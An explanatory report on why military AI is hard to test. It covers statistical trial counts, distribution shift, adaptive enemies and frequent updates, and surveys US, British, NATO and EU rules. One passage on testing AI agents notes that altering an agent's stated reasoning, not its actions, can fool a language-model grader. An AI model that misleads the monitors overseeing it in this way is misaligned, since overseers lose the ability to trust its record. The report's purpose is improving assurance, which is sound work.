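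Ninety-five percent confidence means that a weapon worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that the weapon has a 95 percent probability of meeting the limit. Good weapons can also fail the test. A weapon that errs once in 1,000 tasks has a tenth of the error rate that a 1 percent limit allows, but it would still make at least one error in 299 trials about a quarter of the time. Testers who decide beforehand to allow one error need 473 trials.

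At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test aircraft control software against such limits. They took a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would wait on average more than a million years to see a failure if they ran one copy of the software, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

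Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the testing time enough. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98 percent of inputs after programmers removed its first bug and on fewer than 0.1 percent after they removed six. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and estimated that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required reliability. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years because testers would encounter it so rarely.

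They did allow that the wait falls to 1.3 years if a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. Some decision-support software may receive inputs rarely enough to benefit. But someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the software.

The best-known calculation for driverless cars is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that they were no worse than this, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years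 for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to show an acceptable injury rate.

Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come close to the 275 million, but the company collected them in a service already open to the public and changed the software along the way. Armed forces can seldom gather data from real use in peacetime, because a weapon may go years before its first battle.

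Few military AI systems need a failure limit as strict as an airliner's. An analyst may tolerate a 1 percent error rate in software that sorts drone video, and the 299 labelled clips needed to test for that rate cost little. For such software, it is easier to collect enough trials than to make them resemble real use.

### When trials do not resemble use

Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, considers the RAND conclusion correct if neither the system nor its use changes (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list exchange). *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) sets out the conditions more fully. Testers must draw their trials at random from the mix of situations that users will meet. One trial must not influence another, the system must stay the same, and whoever judges the results must do so correctly.

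The mix of conditions matters because a system's failure rate varies with them. Suppose the reconnaissance drone misses 1 percent of trucks in daylight and 10 percent at dusk. If a tenth of the trucks it encounters appear at dusk, it misses 1.9 percent overall. For a unit that encounters half its trucks at dusk, the same drone misses 5.5 percent. This is a mild distribution shift, since testers have measured both conditions and can recalculate the overall rate. They can't do that if the unit goes to a snowy forest and nobody has tested the drone in snow.

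Snow and dust can be as hard for a drone to handle as an enemy's tactics, but an enemy can deliberately make the conditions it handles badly more common. Drivers who learn that the drone is weak at dusk will move at dusk, and the miss rate will rise to 10 percent without any change in the drone. If they find a netting pattern that always makes the drone miss them, 299 failure-free trials without netting are almost no evidence of how it will perform against them.

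A test set may also contain fewer independent trials than it appears to. For example, 299 frames from one video of one convoy are closer to one trial than to 299. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that a long run of successes may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that assessors need other evidence to rule this out.

Even the result of a trial can be uncertain. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe this problem for software that can make a car brake. If the car brakes and nothing happens, that does not prove it needed to brake. Similarly, a burnt-out truck may leave no evidence of who was using it.

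Testers cannot put stress-test results straight into the formula, because they choose hard cases on purpose. The number of faults they find doesn't measure reliability either. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running, on average. Removing 100 such faults would prevent about one failure in 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten. Testers can still estimate reliability from hard cases if they know how often each kind occurs in use and weight the results by that frequency. When an enemy controls how often hard cases occur, the worst result may be a better guide than any weighted average.

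### When targets are rare

A hypothetical target-recognition program correctly classifies 95 percent of targets and 95 percent of other objects. It examines 10,000 objects, of which 1 percent, or 100, are targets. It flags 95 of the targets and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,900 objects, or 495. The operator therefore sees 590 flagged objects, of which only 95, or 16 percent, are targets.

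If testers had instead used 5,000 targets and 5,000 other objects, the software would have flagged 4,750 targets and 250 other objects, so 95 percent of its flags would have been right. Both results are correct, but a commander who knew only the second would trust the flags far too much.

Testers therefore need to report false alarms and missed targets separately and say how common targets were in the test. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who know only the total number of errors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

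For nine flags in ten to be right, the software could raise only about 10 false alarms among the 9,900 harmless objects, a rate of roughly 0.1 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than that, testers would have to run the software on 2,995 harmless objects without a false alarm. Whether that testing is worth the effort depends on how the flags are used. An analyst with time to check all 590 flagged objects still avoids having to look at all 10,000, but an autonomous weapon might attack the 495 flagged objects that are harmless.

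### New versions and old evidence

Frequent updates multiply these numbers if each new version has to be tested again. With monthly updates, 299 trials become 3,588 a year, and 2,995 become 35,940. Monthly updates are realistic given the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models. A computer can run 3,588 pictures through a model in minutes, but most test programmes could not carry out that many flights, or that many trials with officers making the decisions.

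Slowing the updates also has drawbacks. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) argues that treating AI like hardware would cause unnecessary delays, and that developers improve fielded models quickly with operational data and user feedback. It warns that new data can make a model much worse if the data is corrupted or an enemy has tampered with it.

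Starting again from zero each month may be too strict, because a new version often resembles the last. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence assessors could carry over for a driverless car that had driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessors were certain that the new version was no worse, it would need no further miles to support the same safety claim. If they were 99 percent sure, it would need another 19 million, and if they were 80 percent sure, about 170 million. The last figure is more than twice what the original version needed because the assessors had strong prior evidence that the original was safe, but for the new version they had only their belief that it was no worse.

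Test evidence also loses value when operating conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) models a car that moves from winter to summer driving, with assessors 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. In its example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones. A military system usually moves from a test range to a battlefield, where assessors have much less reason to think that conditions are no worse.

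Waymo's experience supports both sides. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its safety record had held up as it expanded to airports and to Atlanta, which has different road layouts and traffic. But its cars later had problems in freeway construction zones.

Industrial engineers call the use of a system's service history as evidence of its safety a "proven in use" argument. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a recommendation that the two highest safety levels require a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience, and detailed records of even minor changes. A model that changes every month would have difficulty meeting these requirements.

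When a system fails during testing and the fault is fixed, testers also have to decide whether to count the earlier results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record, and assume that the fix changed nothing, than to discard the earlier results and start counting again.

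### Ways to need fewer trials

Instead of running billions of hours of tests, aviation relies on design assurance, a set of rules for writing and checking software. These rules give regulators grounds to expect few faults, but they do not measure a failure rate. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in some cases but probably not in all. Design assurance is also weaker for learned software, because engineers cannot trace its behaviour to written requirements.

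Simulation lets testers run large numbers of trials at low cost. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 10 billion simulated miles and about 20 million real ones, according to Zhao and colleagues. Testers can also simulate scenes that would be too dangerous to stage on a range. But if a simulator renders camouflage netting unrealistically, a million runs will repeat the error, so testers need real trials to check the simulator. The Pentagon test office has sponsored research on this problem, including the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), which covers digital twins (simulations of a particular system).

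Designed experiments let testers learn more from each real trial. Ten conditions with two settings each, such as day or dusk and bare or netted, make 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen trials can include every possible pair of settings. Testers can then find the conditions that cause problems without testing every combination. The method works best when failures depend on one or two conditions at a time and performance changes smoothly between tested points, which testers cannot assume of learned software. It also does not reduce the 2,995 trials needed to show that a failure is rarer than one in 1,000.

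Prior evidence can, in theory, reduce the number of tests needed. Zhao and colleagues recalculated the RAND figure of 275 million miles for assessors who were 90 percent confident, before any road tests, that a car was 100 times safer than human drivers. Those assessors needed 69 million miles, while assessors with only 10 percent confidence needed 476 million. The reduction is therefore only as sound as the initial confidence, and a supplier's enthusiasm is a poor basis for that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify those by conventional methods.

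A narrow operating envelope makes it easier to choose trials that resemble use. Testers could approve the drone only for finding trucks over open desert in daylight, and test it thoroughly under those conditions. Users lose some capability, and the restriction protects them only if they respect it. A unit under attack at dusk may launch the drone anyway, and the enemy may deliberately fight outside the envelope.

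Designers can also limit what a system does while it is running by pairing the model with simpler software that can override it, as they can in aircraft. On a weapon, that software could block any attack outside a marked area or after a set time. But a rule about location cannot protect a bus inside the area, and software that recognises the bus would itself have to be shown to fail rarely. Designers also cannot assume that the model and the software checking it will fail independently. Butler and Finelli found no sound basis for assuming this even when separate teams had written the programs, and two programs that rely on the same camera can both fail when it is dazzled.

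### Readiness levels and AI agents

Two recent proposals would build some of these methods into decisions about military AI. One would change the technology readiness level, a score from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in operation) that the Pentagon has long used for new equipment. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that a model could reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. It proposes adding five gates: alignment with commanders' intentions, confidence justified by tests, governance, data readiness and human readiness. For example, a drone trained only on summer pictures would score poorly on data readiness for winter operations.

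Such a framework would make gaps harder to overlook. It would also let officials field a system that only partly met a criterion if the need was urgent and they recorded the shortfall. But Browne and Bailey set no failure rate or number of trials for any gate, so two programmes could pass on very different evidence. They concede that alignment is partly a matter of judgement and that governance can become box-checking.

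The other proposal concerns AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and sources of information. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project to have agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that repeated runs are comparable and that evidence stays valid until someone declares a change. It concluded that agents weaken all eight.

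Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, completes a 20-step plan without a mistake only 82 percent of the time. An agent's behaviour can also change without a software update. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of activity at sea and passes it from one watch officer to the next, mixing its own inferences with its observations. Nobody retests the agent because its software version stays the same, but its behaviour now depends on memories it did not have during the tests.

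Richard and colleagues recommend approving an agent only for a particular role under stated conditions. Testers would examine the agent's steps as well as its final answer, since it can take an unsafe action and still reach a good result. Separate software would check the most consequential actions against written rules before the agent could carry them out. Testers would also run the same task many times from the same starting memory to measure how much the agent's behaviour normally varies.

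Testing would continue after release. Testers would keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, give it a sample of the inputs that the fielded agent receives, and compare how the two behave. A marked change in behaviour could trigger a new approval, and test evidence would expire under defined conditions even if nobody had changed the software.

These methods are immature. A commander's goal in ordinary language is too vague for testers to prove mathematically that an agent meets it, so written rules can cover only part of the agent's behaviour. Testers can use a language model to grade long records of an agent's steps, but Richard and colleagues cite a study in which altering only the agent's stated reasoning, not its actions, raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. When the frozen copy and the fielded agent disagree, testers must still work out whether the fielded one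 has gone wrong or has responded sensibly to new intelligence. Tests of single agents reveal little about how a group will behave. Richard and colleagues leave methods for testing human supervision to later research, although an officer's approval may be the last check on an agent's plan.

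## What the rules require before military AI is fielded

The main American rules on weapons testing specify which kinds of test a programme must run, who approves the plans, and what must wait until the results are in. They set no minimum number of trials and no maximum failure rate. Congress has written the strictest of these rules into law for large weapons programmes. A separate Pentagon policy also covers autonomous weapons, while fewer laws and policies apply to software that only advises people.

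### Large weapons programmes

A new US weapon is normally built in small numbers first. The US Code defines this "low-rate initial production" as the minimum needed to supply weapons for operational tests, set up a production line and allow output to rise in an orderly way. If the plan is to build more than a tenth of the total at this stage, the Secretary of Defense must explain why.

The U.S. Code's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* bars a major weapons programme from full production until it has completed its initial operational testing. A major programme is, roughly, one that will cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop or billions to buy. The Pentagon test office must approve the test plan and its funding in writing. After the tests, the office reports whether they were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress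 receives the same report as the Secretary of Defense, who can add comments but cannot change it.

Other clauses of the U.S. Code limit the contractor's influence on testing. A contractor's employees may not help run the operational tests of a major programme unless they would also support the weapon in combat. A contractor that helped develop the weapon may not help set the criteria for judging it. The test office decides how many units of a major system to buy for testing, and an assessment based only on simulation or programme documents does not count as an operational test. A separate section of the Code gives the office access to any Pentagon records it needs and lets it send observers to any operational test.

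The U.S. Code also requires live-fire tests before full production. For a major system with features that protect its users, such as a tank, testers load a complete example with its usual fuel and explosives, then fire at it with the munitions it would probably face in combat. They fire new missiles at realistic targets to see how much damage the missiles do. This is the closest military equivalent to bending an airliner's wing until it breaks. The Secretary can waive the tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and the President can suspend the requirement during war or mobilisation.

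These laws give the test office less power than a civil aviation regulator has. The Pentagon must wait for the office's report before it starts full production, but it can go ahead even if the report is damning. The law also restricts production rather than use. If the Pentagon decides to send a weapon into operation early, the test office must report on it "as soon as practicable after the decision".

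The laws also leave large gaps for AI. A live-fire test shows whether a missile destroys a tank, but not whether its software can tell a tank from a bus. If several units buy a cheap drone in separate batches, the purchases may never be large enough to count as a major programme. Full production begins only once, but developers may retrain a model every month for years afterwards.

### Faster routes for urgent needs and software

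Since 2020 the Pentagon has had six routes for buying equipment, which it calls acquisition pathways. One is for urgent needs, with a goal of fielding within two years. Another, the "middle tier", is for prototypes and equipment that the armed forces can field within five years. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, describe a third, the Software Acquisition Pathway, which is now the Pentagon's main route for software. A programme on this route writes its strategies for testing, cybersecurity and support in a planning phase, then builds and releases the software in short cycles.

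Congress left middle-tier and software programmes out of the usual legal definition of a major programme, so the rule on full production does not automatically apply to them. The test office can still place individual programmes under its oversight.

In December 2025, Congress created an alternative testing route in Section 218 of the defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. It covers any programme for software and related hardware that starts after the act became law on December 18, and any other programme that the Secretary designates. These programmes do not have to conduct initial operational testing or write the usual master plan for tests. The Secretary can also exempt them from any other testing paperwork or approval that does not suit a quickly changing product.

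In return, the armed service must write a single test strategy covering both developmental and operational testing, and collect raw data from trials and from use. The government must own the data. The test office has unrestricted access to the data for every programme it oversees, and must evaluate it independently throughout the programme's life. But the office can no longer insist on a particular test or approve the plans in advance.

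This arrangement has advantages for learned software. One large operational test provides little information about a model that developers will replace the following month, and a steady supply of raw data could reveal a decline that a single test would miss. However, the test office can analyse only the data that a programme chooses to collect. If a programme never flies its drone at dusk, the office can report the gap but cannot order the flight. The act also lets programmes use the manufacturer's data and requires a process for checking it independently only "if needed". Congress gave the Secretary until mid-June 2026 to issue detailed guidance and three years to report on whether the new route works.

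### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, was first issued in 2012. The 2023 edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its best-known clause requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

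The directive is more specific about testing. It requires both kinds of weapon to undergo verification and validation, and realistic developmental and operational testing, whichever acquisition route they take. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must also show that it will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions from an operator. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when the parts of a system work together. For weapons that use AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data.

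Testing must continue after release. When developers change the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work as well as before, using automated tools where feasible. If the weapon gains a new mode of operation, testers must study how it behaves in that mode. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its surroundings that call for new tests.

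On paper, the directive covers most of the problems that make learned software hard to test, including intelligent opponents, frequent updates and distribution shift. Unlike aviation rules, however, it sets no numerical limits and requires only "rigorous" testing and failures reduced to "acceptable levels". It makes the Pentagon's research and engineering chief responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but contains none itself. There is a case for setting limits weapon by weapon, since a single number would not suit both a missile interceptor and a drone that hunts trucks. But outsiders then cannot tell how strict the directive is without seeing the limits for each weapon.

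### Senior reviews and exemptions

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the research and engineering chief in the first review and the acquisition chief in the second.

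At the first review, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the programme has a plan for realistic tests. At the second, they check the test evidence, the training, the controls, the legal review and the plans for monitoring the weapon in use. A modified weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. This is a sensible way to handle new versions, but it requires a judgement about what counts as "substantially" different.

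Whether a weapon needs the reviews depends on how its users intend to employ it, as these hypothetical examples show.

| System | How the directive classes it | Senior reviews needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that dives on a truck its operator has picked | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| A drone that searches a valley and attacks any military truck it finds | Autonomous weapon | Yes |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Supervised defence against objects | No |
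| A gun that guards a base and fires at people without an operator choosing them | Autonomous weapon | Yes |
| A device that disables enemy drones with radio signals | Non-lethal weapon used against objects | No |
| An unarmed drone that finds and labels trucks | Outside the directive | No |
| Headquarters software that recommends targets | Outside the directive | No |

The exemption for supervised defence has a practical basis. Navies have used automatic guns against missiles for decades because sailors cannot aim quickly enough, and the targets are objects rather than people. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's testing requirements, and the programme should document why the exemption applies.

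The distinction between the first two drones in the table is much finer. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if the operator selects a particular formation of tanks and leaves the weapon to attack it, but as autonomous if the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model. The hardware could be identical, and the only difference might be one software setting. The exemption covers only weapons with no intended autonomous mode, and commanders need approval to use a weapon outside its exemption.

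The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need" if any of the four officials who conduct them asks. The directive's testing requirements still apply after a waiver, but senior officials outside the programme no longer check whether the tests were good enough.

The reviews apply before "fielding", which the directive defines as making a weapon available for operational use, including as a prototype. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so a unit could try an autonomous weapon in an exercise without the second review. It would need approval or a waiver to use the same weapon in combat.

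Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, found that no weapon was known to have gone through one (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023). When campaigners asked in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. There may have been no programme that needed a review, or the Pentagon may have kept the reviews secret.

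### Whether the directive changed in 2026

The 2023 edition of the directive still appeared to be in force in mid-2026. The July/August issue of Arms Control Today described its review process as the existing one. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed updating because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive, and a 2024 law requires yearly reports on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Neither law requires the Pentagon to tell the public.

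The rules may be revised, because in January 2026 the Secretary ordered the Pentagon AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with a new strategy that prioritizes speed.

### Why decision-support software falls outside

Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. Software such as the Maven Smart System, which recommends targets on a screen, therefore falls outside the directive if the Pentagon treats it as separate from the weapons that carry out the strikes. The directive mentions software that finds or prioritises targets only as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. Its testing rules could apply to a program inside a missile launcher but not to the same program in a headquarters.

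The reasoning behind this is that a person decides whether to strike, and separate rules govern that decision. This is convincing when the person has the time and information to check a recommendation, but much weaker when an officer has to approve hundreds a day, because automation bias can lead the officer to accept whatever the software recommends. Yet the directive's requirement for a clear, understandable operator interface does not apply to such software.

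The directive also excludes cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, said other policies already covered them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

Decision-support software must still follow the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which require every AI system to have well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. This is a demanding standard for an open-ended language model, but the principles do not specify any tests.

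### Why an authority to operate does not test accuracy

Software on a military network also needs an authority to operate, a security approval that does not show whether the software works well. Under the process that US agencies have long used, a team estimates how much harm would result if someone stole the system's data, tampered with it or shut the system down. The team then chooses security controls, such as encryption, access limits and activity logs, from a standard government catalogue. Assessors check the controls, and an official decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

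One property they protect is "integrity", which means that nobody has improperly altered the data or the software, not that the system is accurate. A model might label a bus as a troop carrier because its training pictures contained too few buses. If nobody has tampered with the model, it still has integrity and can receive an authority to operate.

The process does protect against serious dangers. An enemy who broke into a targeting system could corrupt its recommendations, and an accuracy test done the month before would not reveal it. But "authorised" means only that an official accepted the software's security risks. The same applies to the Pentagon's approval of ChatGPT.

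Under an arrangement called reciprocity, one part of the Pentagon can accept another's security assessment instead of repeating it. This saves a lot of work when both use the same system. Accuracy test results are harder to reuse, because a system's accuracy varies from task to task.

### Which AI testing guidance is binding

Pentagon staff must follow the department's directives, instructions and manuals unless a senior official changes or waives them. Its guidebooks and frameworks offer advice.

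The most relevant binding document on AI testing is the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), an operational testing manual that requires independent test data and an assessment of the users. It covers AI-enabled systems in general, including weapons, decision-support software and systems that the Pentagon buys through non-standard routes. The manual implements a broader instruction, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). The test office's director approved both on December 9, 2024, a year before Congress created the alternative route for software. A new software programme must therefore reconcile the manual's test procedures with a law that exempts it from much of the usual process.

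Much of the detailed technical guidance is only advice, including the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems and its later one on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025). The Pentagon AI office's guidance on testing AI models is also supplementary. Advice can be useful in a young field, since a binding rule written in 2024 might have forced testers to keep using outdated methods. But a programme manager with a deadline can skip the advice.

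Lugo and Davis examined how this mixture affects a programme office. They invented a programme called Targeting AI, which combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. They followed it through the planning phase of the software route and asked whether the office could tell clearly enough from the Pentagon's documents what to do. For comparison, they did the same for conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights.

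| Concern | Guidance for the targeting program | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and assurance | Explicit, with the AI office's supplementary guidance | The core documents lack AI-specific criteria |
| Training data and rights to it | Partial | No minimum standard for recording where data came from or checking its labels |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No full record linking each release to its data and model |
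| Updates and monitoring | Partial | No clear trigger for retraining |
| Human oversight | Partial | No standard point at which someone must check it |

Testing came out best of the five, but only because Lugo and Davis counted the supplementary guidance. The core documents contain little on how to set pass marks for a system whose answers vary, or how to map its operating envelope. An office that overlooked the supplementary guidance might test a learned model as if it were ordinary software. The core documents were generally sufficient for the flight planner.

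The gaps in the other four rows also affect testing. If the office has no full record of which data and model went into a release, testers cannot be sure that the version in the field is the one they examined. If nobody has set a trigger for retraining, a model can get worse without breaking any rule.

The study assessed documents rather than real programmes. One researcher with experience of defence acquisition made all the ratings, and another expert might have judged some of them differently. The researchers compiled their list of documents in November 2025, before Congress changed the rules for new software programmes. Their results are best read as showing where a conscientious office would have to improvise.

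### The January 2026 AI strategy

On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy that treats parts of the testing process as an obstacle (Department of War, 2026). The strategy orders officials to "eliminate blockers" to data sharing, authorities to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring, among other activities. It also asks them to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war".

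The wording could mean either removing tests that slow down fielding or removing whatever slows down the tests, such as a shortage of ranges or a long wait for data. The two would have opposite effects on quality. The rest of the passage is about policies that "inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that speed is the main aim under either reading.

The strategy creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning any that do not come from an act of Congress. The board cannot cancel operational or live-fire testing where the law requires it. But Directive 3000.09 and the manual on operational testing are Pentagon policies, so the board appears to have the power to waive their requirements, though the strategy mentions neither document. The directive has its own waiver procedure, which requires a decision by the Deputy Secretary,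 and the strategy does not say whether the board can bypass it.

The research and engineering chief is responsible for the board and oversees developmental testing of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. A companion memorandum made the same official the department's sole chief technology officer, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. The Pentagon AI office and the centre that manages test facilities are among the organisations this official leads. Putting them together could help fix shortages of test equipment quickly, but it also makes one person responsible for both the speed of fielding and much of the evidence on whether a system is ready. The Pentagon test office remains separate.

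The strategy requires the AI office to arrange for the latest commercial AI models to be available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. Thirty days is enough to run a model through many thousands of test questions, especially if the supplier provides it early, but it leaves little time to find out how officers use its answers under pressure. Security approval and installation also have to happen within that month.

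The strategy also requires monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy AI, and measures of how much people use it and how it affects their missions. The unclassified text doesn't require a similar report on error rates. It orders benchmarks for "model objectivity", which concern ideological slant. It also says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It does call for continuous field experiments with rapid user feedback, which could reveal many faults if someone records them systematically.

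### NSPM-11 and the counter-drone guidance

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it repeats the one-month target for new models and calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". One of its four pillars is assurance, which means ensuring that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

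Kane and Chaudhry consider the removal of many old barriers long overdue. But they object that the memorandum sets a date for the deployment target without assigning assurance to any office or directing money to it. This makes it much easier to show whether a model arrived within a month than to show that someone neglected a duty no one was assigned.

The Pentagon's rules on counter-drone defences create a similar imbalance. In late September 2026 Hegseth issued a directive to speed up counter-drone work, and a spokesperson for the responsible task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A revised memorandum of November 5 tells officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent,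 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The same article reports that legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's lawyers through the task force's own legal adviser.

Neither article describes changes to the testing rules, but an official who asks for another month of trials now has to report the delay as a risk. Vincent mentions no such report for an official who approves equipment on little evidence. Many of these weapons would also qualify for Directive 3000.09's exemption for supervised defence of bases, so no senior review would catch a weak test programme. Drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, so the urgency is understandable, but a counter-drone weapon that mistakes a small civilian aircraft for a drone could kill the people on board.

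### Proposals in Congress

In the December 2025 act, Congress relaxed testing rules for new software programmes but also told the Pentagon to set up a team to develop common methods for assessing AI models.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next defence authorisation act with much stricter provisions on autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today reports that the draft would put Directive 3000.09's review process into law and set testing criteria. Weapons would have to let operators intervene, include a fail-safe that allows manual control, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon test office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds, would have to ensure that the weapons work against adaptive enemies.

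The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This record, a military equivalent of aviation's failure reports, would help testers choose realistic trials. Committee members from both parties accepted the provisions, which largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy.

Putting the reviews into law would prevent the Barrier Removal Board from waiving them, because it can waive only non-statutory requirements. But a committee draft has no legal force. The Senate and the House of Representatives have to agree on a final text and the President has to sign it, and provisions often change or are dropped before then.

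### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain's main policy is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers AI throughout defence, including office software and decision-support systems as well as weapons. Teams have to assess the ethical risks of a project and gather evidence of safety and reliability throughout its life. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for AI, and the riskiest projects need approval from higher up.

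JSP 936 is broader than its American counterpart, but both are policies rather than laws, and neither sets a general limit on failures. Britain already requires safety cases for much of its military equipment, so testers have an established way to present their evidence. However, the Nimrod accident showed that a safety case can be worthless if nobody examines it critically.

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024. According to Callahan, the strategy has six principles, including reliability, traceability and lawfulness, and aims to create a shared framework for testing and verification. NATO also has a network of test centres for new technology. The strategy helps members compare methods, but they still approve their own weapons, so it does not stop any of them from fielding an untested system.

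The European Union's AI Act sets detailed requirements for data quality, accuracy and human oversight in high-risk civilian systems, such as software that sorts job applications. It excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as software that sorts targets, because defence remains mostly a national responsibility. The act can still apply if a police force buys a military image-recognition program for civilian work.

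### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. About 175 states are party to the protocol, which makes this the most widespread legal duty to examine weapons before use. But only a minority are known to carry out reviews regularly, and the protocol does not require them to publish the results.

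A legal review can depend heavily on test evidence. The laws of war forbid weapons that cannot distinguish military targets from civilians, so a lawyer reviewing an autonomous drone needs to know how often it confuses the two, and in what conditions. Callahan argues that testing is a practical way for lawyers to answer such questions about AI. But Article 36 does not specify an acceptable error rate or a testing method, so a lawyer might approve the drone in good faith even if it was tested only at noon over a dry range.

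States also disagree about what needs reviewing. Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Software that selects targets for human approval could count as a means or method, and some lawyers argue that it should, but a government that regards it as an ordinary information system may skip the review. If a model is retrained after review, the lawyer who approved it may never hear about the new version.

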